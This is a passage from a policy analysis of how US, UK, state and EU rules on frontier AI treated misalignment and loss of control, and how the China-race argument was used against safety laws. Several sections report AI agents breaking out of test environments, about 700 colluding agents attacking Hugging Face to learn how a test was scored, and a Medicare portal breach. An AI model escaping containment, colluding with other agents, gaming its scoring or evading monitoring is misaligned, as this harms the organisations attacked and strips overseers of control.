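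Another paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), is about supervising a model whose work is too hard for people to check. In debate, two copies of a model argue over an answer and point out each other's mistakes to a judge. The paper sets out what would have to be true before a company could trust a model trained this way to do AI research without sabotaging it. The UK AI Security Institute paid for this work, although it has little to do with espionage.

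### Why the same word had different effects

RUSI treats the two renamings as part of one drift from safety towards security, but the new remits set different priorities. In a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes, Britain promised to concentrate on "the most serious risks" from AI. The American centre was to focus on "demonstrable risks". Loss of control is an obvious candidate for the most serious risks, but in June 2025 it was much harder to class as demonstrable, because nobody had seen a model escape and do harm.

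A respectable argument for the American choice is that officials can't easily enforce a rule about something they can't measure. Loss of control still has no accepted measurement, as Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on a proposal from OpenAI. (This is Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, not the CSET researcher.) But *RepliBench* came out two months before the American remit, so the lack of an accepted measurement was a reason to develop tests, which a government could fund if it wanted them.

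OpenAI's June 2026 proposal also shows that the term "security" can be defined broadly enough to include alignment. It lists "autonomy, alignment, and other threats to national security" alongside hacking and biological misuse.

Politics explains more of the difference than the wording does. In Washington, "AI safety" had come to mean the Democrats' policy. In Britain, a Conservative government had founded the institute and Labour had kept it, so neither party had much reason to attack the subject. The British institute also had researchers, partners and published work to defend by the time it changed its name.

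### The agents that broke out

An incident in July 2026 made loss of control much easier to demonstrate. During an OpenAI cybersecurity test, some AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another broke into Hugging Face. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026).

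They seem to have broken in mainly to learn how the test was scored. This is the same kind of misalignment as when a coding model rewrites its own tests. No foreign government or criminal was behind the break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot".

There were other cases. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) counts four incidents in which Anthropic's models got from a test environment onto the internet and into other organisations' systems, and Meta also disclosed an incident. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government heard about it only in September.

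The June order was badly suited to all this. In it, the White House sought to protect computers against "external threats" and told prosecutors to pursue anyone who "utilizes" AI to break into one. Six or seven weeks later, hundreds of agents broke into a company, though no one was using them to do so.

### A pledge, a task force and a proposed compact

On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino sets out its terms. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

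- internal controls that monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems "in unintended ways";
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The signatories left open the possibility of turning these measures into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before their models began hacking outside systems,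 which weakens the case for self-policing. By November the administration still hadn't explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News.

| | Covers misalignment? | Who gets the results? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Yes | The government | Yes, until January 2025 |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | No, only hacking ability | The government | No |
| The accord, September 2026 | Yes | The company, its auditor and its board | No |

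So misalignment returned to federal policy, but in a weaker form than the one Trump had revoked.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are members. Because the Director of National Intelligence leads it, the task force closely resembles a security body in form. *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a statement that its purpose is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" and to protect Americans' interests. Trump gave the study of AI's risks to a different body, the president's council of science advisers.

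Britain's response was more direct. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a point where it improves itself without human direction. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. None of these depends on there being an enemy. The compact is only a proposal, and according to Business Quarter, Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

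### Did officials treat the incidents as a security matter?

Officials in Washington mostly did not act on misalignment, as a comparison with the Fable affair shows. In June the Commerce Department cut off access for all foreigners about a day after learning of a weakness in one model's safeguards. In July hundreds of AI agents attacked another company, and the federal response was a voluntary pledge at the end of September. The July attack did actual damage to an outsider, but the June case raised the prospect of foreigners misusing a powerful model, and according to one report, officials suspected a China-linked group. This difference in response is roughly what one would expect if security officials need to see an enemy before they act.

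Other explanations fit too. The administration was feuding with Anthropic in June but had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI. The Fable directive had also gone badly, so officials may not have wanted to try another. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance openly preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, which would have led to a soft response to nearly anything. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence for the mechanism.

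The incidents seem to have achieved what three years of argument had not. The accord asks American developers to monitor the alignment of their own models, which no earlier Trump document had done. Its wording about models that hack in unintended ways follows the companies' disclosures so closely that it very likely drew on them. Advocates still deserve some credit, because they had promoted outside audits and evaluations for years and had proposals ready. The midterm elections were also five weeks away and the public was getting nervous, so officials had a political reason to hold a signing ceremony, whatever they thought about misalignment.

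### How much of the loss the security argument caused

The new administration's views explain most of what the US government dropped. Vance dismissed safety in February 2025 and NIST sent out its instruction in March, both before the centre got its security remit in June, so the remit can't have caused either. Lutnick complained in June that people had used national security as a cover for regulation, which suggests the security argument had not won him over.

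The US centre's budget can't account for the change in what it worked on, because the centre was short of money both before and after 2025. The small budget does help explain why there was so little misalignment work to defend. A centre with $10 million a year that has to test for hacking and weapons risks will probably put off misalignment, which lacks good tests.

This rough estimate of the security argument's effect defines a loss as no federal testing body having misalignment in its remit at the end of 2025. With the argument, the centre had an 85 percent chance of surviving, on the earlier guess, and perhaps a 90 percent chance of losing misalignment if it survived. Including the 15 percent chance of closure, the chance of a loss was about 92 percent. Without the argument, the centre had a 60 percent chance of surviving and perhaps a 70 percent chance of losing misalignment if it survived,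 given who was in charge. Including the 40 percent chance of closure, the chance of a loss was 82 percent.

By the usual formula, there is at least a 10 percent chance that the loss would not have happened without the security argument. This is a minimum because the argument also protected the centre. Given these guesses, the probability can't exceed 20 percent, so the argument's share of the blame is low on the scale used for credit.

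The cyber-only order of June 2026 isn't a reason to blame the argument more. The order left out biological weapons as well as misalignment, and bioterrorists are exactly the sort of enemy a security agency looks for, so the search for an enemy doesn't explain its narrow scope.

The stronger objection to the security argument is about 2023 and 2024, when American officials were still open to persuasion. Amodei ranked tests for loss of control below those for weapons, and the US institute devoted its first guidance to misuse. A list of the work the government later dropped leaves out work that nobody started. If advocates had pressed misalignment harder in those years, the centre might have had a team and some results that members of Congress could defend, though the new administration might have scrapped those too. In Britain, Sunak had talked about loss of control from the start, and the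 institute was able to keep working on it after being renamed.

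## How the race with China was used against safety rules

Critics also blame the security argument for a bigger loss than the misalignment work. They say that talk of a race with China gave politicians and companies an excuse for refusing safety rules altogether, and that safety advocates helped spread it. The charge has four steps:

1. Safety advocates stressed rivalry with China.
2. That made the idea of an AI race more believable.
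3. Opponents of regulation used the idea to defeat safety rules.
4. Safety advocates therefore share the blame.

### What advocates said about the race

Several prominent safety advocates stressed rivalry with China, and at least one had earlier warned against it. According to The Cairo Review, Amodei said in 2017 that a US-China race could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that in 2023 he told senators that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Other safety advocates were calling for a pause that year, so Amodei was using the rivalry to argue against a safety measure.

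By late 2024 Amodei favoured an "entente strategy", which Transformer traces to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then liberalise in exchange for a share of AI's benefits, or face a stronger allied military.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in the June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to keep America ahead. For safety, it relied on a version of Amodei's "breathing room" argument, in which America would "cash in" some of its lead by spending extra time on alignment when AI was improving fastest. America could then use its strong position to negotiate an international safety regime. Soon after the essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy,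 chips and data centres.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that this plan assumes China would let America reach superintelligence without starting a war to prevent it. The plan also assumes that the American government would want a safety regime once it had won. The second assumption looks less plausible now than in 2024, since the Trump administration kept the goal of winning and showed little interest in alignment for most of its first two years.

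"Superintelligence Strategy", the March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, used rivalry to argue for restraint. It proposed deterring rivals with threats of sabotage, keeping chips and model weights away from rogue actors, and making more AI chips in America. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, it warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival, and called this "global Russian roulette". Helen Toner of CSET rejected the race idea outright. She called American fears of Chinese AI groundless and said they should not decide how America regulates, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*.

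### The race before 2023

The idea of an AI race with China took hold in Washington independently of safety advocates, after China's government published its July 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

| Year | Who invoked China | What for |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored article | To compare AI with the space race |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg, at a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling of user data | To oppose limits on uses such as facial recognition |
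| 2019 | Defense Secretary Mark Esper | To get technology companies to work with the military |
| 2021 | The National Security Commission on AI | To raise Pentagon spending on AI fivefold and tighten controls on chipmaking tools |

Abiri reports that the notes prepared for Zuckerberg's appearance included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Facebook was therefore using competition with China as an argument against regulation five years before Amodei and Matheny testified. According to Responsible Statecraft, the company, since renamed Meta, later spent more than $85 million on the American Edge Project, a lobbying group that called AI regulation "pro-China legislation" in its advertisements.

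The AI safety community played some part in this early history, through Matheny and CSET. But defence contractors, the Pentagon and Facebook had their own reasons to talk about China, which didn't depend on any theory of AI catastrophe.

People worried about advanced AI added the idea that one country could permanently win what had been a general competition over technology. Bostrom had written about "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that whoever holds it can dominate everyone else, though The Cairo Review notes that he did not have great-power rivalry in mind. After ChatGPT's release, according to Transformer, Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was close and that the first country to reach it might gain this kind of advantage.

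Most of the officials who later used the race with China to argue against safety rules didn't believe it was a race to imminent AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. David Sacks thought America would win by getting the world to use its technology. They meant a commercial race, an older argument that Zuckerberg had used in 2018. This is the best reason to doubt that safety advocates made the argument against regulation much stronger. Still, a senator who hears about "the AI race" from both Anthropic and Meta may not notice that the two companies mean different things.

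### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required them to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, presented dangers such as new pathogens and cyberattacks on the power grid as matters of national security and public safety. He made this case before opponents used national security to argue against the bill.

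Opponents of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, argued that it would weaken America's position against China. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", as Transformer reports. In a letter of 21 August 2024, OpenAI argued that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's advantage over countries such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision of it.

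Opponents gave more space to arguments that didn't involve China. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) warned near the start that Chinese companies were catching up. But the letter's seven headings are about startups, criminal penalties, civil liability, California's economy, vague drafting, the shutdown requirement and open-source models. China comes up again only as one of the places where developers might move. House Science Committee Democrats raised an objection unrelated to China, that AI safety was still an unsolved technical problem.

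The bill still passed the state senate 32 to 1 in May and the assembly 48 to 16 in August, and the senate then approved the amended version 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Senate votes against the bill rose from one to nine even though Wiener had weakened it in between, so the campaign probably had some effect.

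Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests the economic arguments carried weight. He didn't mention China, and he rejected the view that California should not regulate matters of national security.

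A governor who had vetoed the bill to help America beat China would have had little reason to hide that motive, which would have sounded patriotic. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance, before anyone read the veto message, that the race argument had decided the veto. The chance that the message would never mention China might be 30 percent if the argument had been decisive and 80 percent if it hadn't. By Bayes' rule, the message's silence on China then lowers the probability to about 14 percent.

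### Paris and the AI Action Plan

In Washington the race argument was much more prominent. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks said that R1 proved Trump right to revoke the order, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But Republicans had promised the repeal in their 2024 platform, so R1 gave the administration a justification after the fact.

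Three weeks later in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. He also spoke of authoritarian governments stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda, and cautioned Europeans against working with them. Abiri treats this as a central example of security being used against regulation. In the passages quoted, however, Vance makes an economic point about rules and a separate security point about China. He could have left out the security point and still opposed European regulation.

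That March, when the government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, the companies tied the race with China more closely to their case against regulation. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state laws could harm both competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Transformer found that OpenAI invoked China in support of every proposal in its submission, including looser copyright rules for training data. Google also cited national security, and asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

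Anthropic also endorsed American dominance and wanted the government to remove regulatory barriers to energy projects and AI deployment. But it wanted federal agencies to be able to test any powerful model quickly. Unlike the other two submissions, then, its submission used the rivalry with China partly to argue for more oversight. The published plan discouraged state regulation and recommended government testing, so each company got some of what it had asked for.

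### The attempts to override state laws

Congress hasn't passed a law overriding state AI rules, though the White House and some members have tried since May 2025.

| Date | Attempt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, in a budget bill | Passed the House; removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force to sue states and withheld some broadband money from them | In force, without a court ruling on its main claims |
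| March 2026 | A White House framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Recommendation only |
| June 2026 | A draft House bill to override state laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors now back a different approach |
| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules can displace laws like Colorado's | Proposal only |

Supporters of the ten-year ban warned that America would lose to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, said the way to win was to "outrace them in innovation". The House passed the ban as part of a budget bill, by a single vote, but that is weak evidence of what members thought of the ban. The Senate voted on the ban itself on 1 July 2025 and rejected it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because supporters gave up once they saw they would lose. Even so, the race argument failed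 to save the ban despite a sympathetic Congress and a friendly president.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the June 2026 draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Trahan proposed on 19 November to turn this ban into a floor, which would override only weaker state laws. Democrats take over the House in January, which makes a floor more likely than a ban.

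Colorado is the clearest case of a state retreating. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with one based mostly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the change removed many safety and testing requirements. The original law mainly covered automated decisions on matters such as hiring, so losing it matters less for catastrophic risk than losing SB 1047 did.

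The race argument may have done more damage to federal bills that never reached a vote. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said before the 2024 election that Republicans wouldn't support any meaningful AI regulation, to protect American technological dominance. Marc Andreessen has said that politicians who favour regulation at first change their tone once he brings up China. Andreessen has an interest in seeming persuasive, but lobbyists probably wouldn't keep using the argument if it never worked.

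### Voluntary tests as a reason to reject binding rules

A stronger version of the charge doesn't depend on the race with China. Some opponents of state laws argued that state rules were unnecessary because of the federal security work that safety advocates had helped to create.

The National Venture Capital Association's *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024) argued that the California bill would cause confusion because Biden's executive order already required developers to report on models with serious implications for national security. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he cited the US testing centre's work on national security risks as an example of the evidence-based approach he wanted. Trump revoked Biden's order less than four months later. California had given up a binding law partly because of a federal effort that proved fragile.

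OpenAI made a similar case in its 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, which compared state-by-state AI rules to hindering the companies that won the space race. OpenAI also cited its agreement to let the US centre test its models for abilities relevant to national security, and called for California to align its rules with federal and global standards. The testing was voluntary, so OpenAI was offering a commitment it could withdraw as a substitute for binding law.

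The security argument directly helped opponents here, because advocates had asked for national security testing and opponents then cited it against safety rules. But any federal safety programme would have been just as useful to them, whatever reasons its founders gave. Advocates could have limited the damage by insisting from the start that voluntary tests were no substitute for law.

### The critics' case in full

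Abiri makes the most careful case against using the race to justify trading oversight for speed, a trade he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice." He argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained this way will last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that going faster makes a country safer. He challenges the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, it is not worth giving up safety rules to get it.

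A benchmark gap understates the lead over China if small differences in score reflect large differences in ability, and other estimates still put China six to nine months behind. Abiri's argument is still strong, because a repealed law usually stays repealed for much longer than nine months.

Abiri replaces the race argument with the security argument. He wants regulation because unregulated AI will help hackers, spread the ability to make biological weapons and lead to systems nobody can control. He takes the division into near, medium and long-term dangers from Amodei's 2023 testimony. On this account, advocates were right to argue from security but should not have stressed China.

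In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of using an arms race and speculative existential risks to loosen the standards for military systems. They wrote the paper for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Engineers have long judged dangerous technology against a limit on acceptable harm. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths per million people a year. Democratic institutions were meant to set such limits, and engineers were meant to show that a system met them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now set their own limits, and use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so loosely that a model can seem to have passed a test that was never carried out.

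This is a good criticism of the vocabulary, and it applies to safety advocates as much as to companies. It is less convincing about who lowered military standards. The clearest recent change was Trump's June 2026 memorandum favouring faster adoption, and his administration had disowned AI safety. Anthropic, the company closest to the safety movement, was meanwhile in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

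### Is China racing?

The public evidence is mostly against the claim that China is racing to build AGI, though if it is, opponents of regulation have at least a serious point. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, is about using AI throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI. According to Transformer, Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

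Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build it. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips. A low budget may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition, and a secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China isn't obviously trying to beat America to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". That seems right, but they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote the study behind Transformer's investigation, so the two findings are not fully independent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

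China also regulates AI, which weakens the claim that safety rules make a country lose the race. Its 2023 measures on generative AI dropped a plan for blanket licensing, probably to help its companies, but still required companies to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the government.

Werner warns that talk of a race with China could be self-fulfilling. If American companies keep saying that whoever comes second will be permanently subjugated, a Chinese leader who believes them would have reason to join the race or try to stop it.

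### How much blame the advocates deserve

In reply to the charge, advocates say that rivalry would have dominated American AI policy anyway, and the history before 2023 supports this well. They also say that keeping quiet about China would have left the subject to people with no interest in safety. That is a good reason to talk about China, but not to endorse a contest that America must win. Toner showed that someone with standing in Washington could talk about China while arguing against the race.

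The advocates' talk of rivalry with China deserves little blame for the lack of domestic rules. In December 2026, no federal law required safety tests of frontier models. As a rough guess, the chance of that outcome was 95 percent with such talk and 90 percent without it. Under the usual formula, these figures imply a chance of at least 5 percent and at most about 11 percent that there would have been such a law if the advocates had not talked of rivalry. The chance that their talk made the difference is probably lower still for the veto of SB 1047, because the race itself is unlikely to have decided the veto.

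Advocates bear more blame for the lack of cooperation with China, perhaps a moderate amount, because they had more influence on the Biden officials who came to see AGI as a prize for one country than they ever had on Cruz or Vance. A government that has promised to beat China will find it hard to reach an agreement with it to slow down. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the first line of Trump's Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Trade disputes and Taiwan would have obstructed an agreement anyway.

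## Safety rules that passed without the security argument

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker California law on frontier AI from the same sponsor, Scott Wiener. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, and the European Union had already adopted stricter duties. All of these rules are binding, while Congress has passed no binding rules for frontier models. Supporters of the laws argued mainly from public safety, openness and trust. They didn't rely on the security argument about China, but they did use the one about attackers to some extent when they talked about weapons and hacking.

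### What the four laws require

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the country. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Such a developer must:

- publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it;
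- publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model;
- send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The law also protects employees who report dangers. It sets no standard for the frameworks themselves, so a company can comply by publishing a poor one and following it.

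SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The definition therefore includes loss of control. It also fits a runaway agent better than a criminal who uses a chatbot, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts more or less alone.

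SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone, or if the model deceived its developer to get round monitoring and so made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether OpenAI had to report the break-in probably depends on whether an unauthorised message board counts as deception.

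Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An early State Senate version would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version closely follows California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk. It also cut the maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It is still stricter than California's law in several respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*,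 a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new developer-funded office before operating a frontier model in the state.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 and added a requirement for yearly independent audits of the largest developers. California's legislators had dropped a similar requirement to satisfy opponents. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that Illinois largely modelled its law on the other two, so the Illinois law very probably covers loss of control as well.

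The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to fix problems, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The EU's code of practice, which companies may follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four main risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation.

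| | Applies from | Incident reports | Outside checks | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; some duties later | 72 hours | Yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU duties | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Without undue delay | Commission can evaluate models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

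For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the EU's maximum fine is €600 million, roughly 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that size could treat the American fines as a minor expense, though it might still worry that a lawsuit would hurt its reputation.

### How much of the case was about security

SB 53 opens with 16 findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. None mentions China or national security. Most are about transparency, public trust and the benefits of AI. Only one names particular dangers: hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

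Newsom presented SB 53 as good for business. In his official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), he promised rules that protect communities while the industry "continues to thrive".

The legislature's experts took loss of control seriously. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for the final hearing, gives this risk more space than hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons combined. The analysis also draws on a report that Newsom had commissioned after the veto, which compared what AI companies know about their models with what tobacco companies knew and concealed about smoking. That is a consumer protection argument, which does not depend on a foreign threat.

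The campaign for SB 53 included people with little interest in defence. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth safety groups told Newsom in a letter that similar rules for early social media might have protected children. Trade unions supported the bill. The law also plans a public computing cluster, so Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, puts wider access to computing power ahead of safety in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025).

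In New York the security argument was more visible. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, began by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts. But the background notes in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) mention biological weapons, automated crime, stolen models and the use of American AI for surveillance in China, as well as loss of control. Illinois's sponsor spoke more generally of a duty to confront catastrophic risks, according to *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* (Illinois Senate Democrats).

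In California, security was cited as a reason to publish less as well as a reason to act. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed SB 53, warned that foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that companies send to the state, and that the disclosure rules "could unintentionally make us less safe". By then the bill already let companies redact published documents for national security reasons and made the summaries about internal models confidential.

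The security argument played even less of a part in the duties the EU imposes. The AI Act is based on the EU's power to regulate its single market, and it exempts military and national security uses. Its definition of systemic risk mentions "public security", but lists it alongside public health, safety and fundamental rights.

The attacker version of the argument probably played a real but secondary part in the three states. It supplied the most concrete examples of a catastrophe and much of its legal definition. The China version of the argument played almost no part.

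Wiener talked less about national security the second time, but that may not explain why he succeeded, because the bill itself had changed much more than the arguments for it. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish what they do. It dropped SB 1047's outside audits, its shutdown requirement, and its fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, which would have meant a maximum fine of at least $10 million for any covered model. Anthropic told legislators that it and its main competitors already followed similar practices, and Meta welcomed the law. The votes were lopsided, which usually means that nobody powerful expected to lose much. California's senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 to 0, and the votes in Illinois were 110 to 0 and 52 to 5, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor relaying Broadband Breakfast.

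### The four laws and the federal measures

| Measure | Binding? | Public or secret? | Risks covered | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three state laws | Yes, but companies write their own frameworks | Frameworks public, incident reports confidential | Weapons, crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | Large developers active in those states |
| EU duties | Yes | Law and code public; companies report mainly to regulators | Weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation | Models on the EU market |
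| Executive Order 14409 | No | Tests classified, framework unpublished | Hacking | Developers who take part |
| US testing centre | No | No longer publishing by November 2026 | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Companies with agreements, and some Chinese models |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Rules public | Mainly misuse by the Chinese state | Worldwide |
| DNA screening | Yes, for federally funded buyers | Rules public | Biological weapons | Federally funded research |
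| White House accord | No | Terms public, results stay with the companies | Misalignment and hacking | Companies that signed |

The state and European laws do better than the federal frontier-model measures on the first three points because they bind companies, make at least some information public, and cover loss of control. The chip controls and DNA screening are also binding, but neither governs how developers test or supervise models.

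Reach is harder to compare. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimated the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Anyone can also read a framework that a company publishes for California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Yet California and New York exclude the federal government's lawful activities from their definitions of catastrophic risk, which leaves out most of what the Pentagon might do with a model. The revenue threshold also exempts smaller developers from the main duties. California's business groups cited DeepSeek as an example of a company that could build a dangerous model without being large.

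The three state laws are binding, but there is little evidence yet that any of them has made a model safer. Two haven't taken effect, and California's first public summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 2027. A federal tester who finds a flaw that the company then fixes may do more good than a published framework that nobody checks.

The federal measures could also have been public and mandatory, even though officials justified them on security grounds. In his *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), Senator Adam Schiff asked the administration to work with Congress to put a public framework into law, and argued that clear standards would "strengthen, not weaken, national security".

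### Why states are a poor guide to Washington

States like California can't stop Nvidia from selling chips to China or show a company's engineers classified intelligence. Only the federal government can, so advocates who wanted those things had to talk to security officials in Washington, whatever arguments they preferred.

The state legislatures also differ from Congress. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all three states, whereas a bill in Congress usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. The EU differs from Congress even more. It regulates products of all kinds before harm occurs, and the final deal included binding duties for these models even though France, Germany and Italy had pushed for self-regulation in late 2023.

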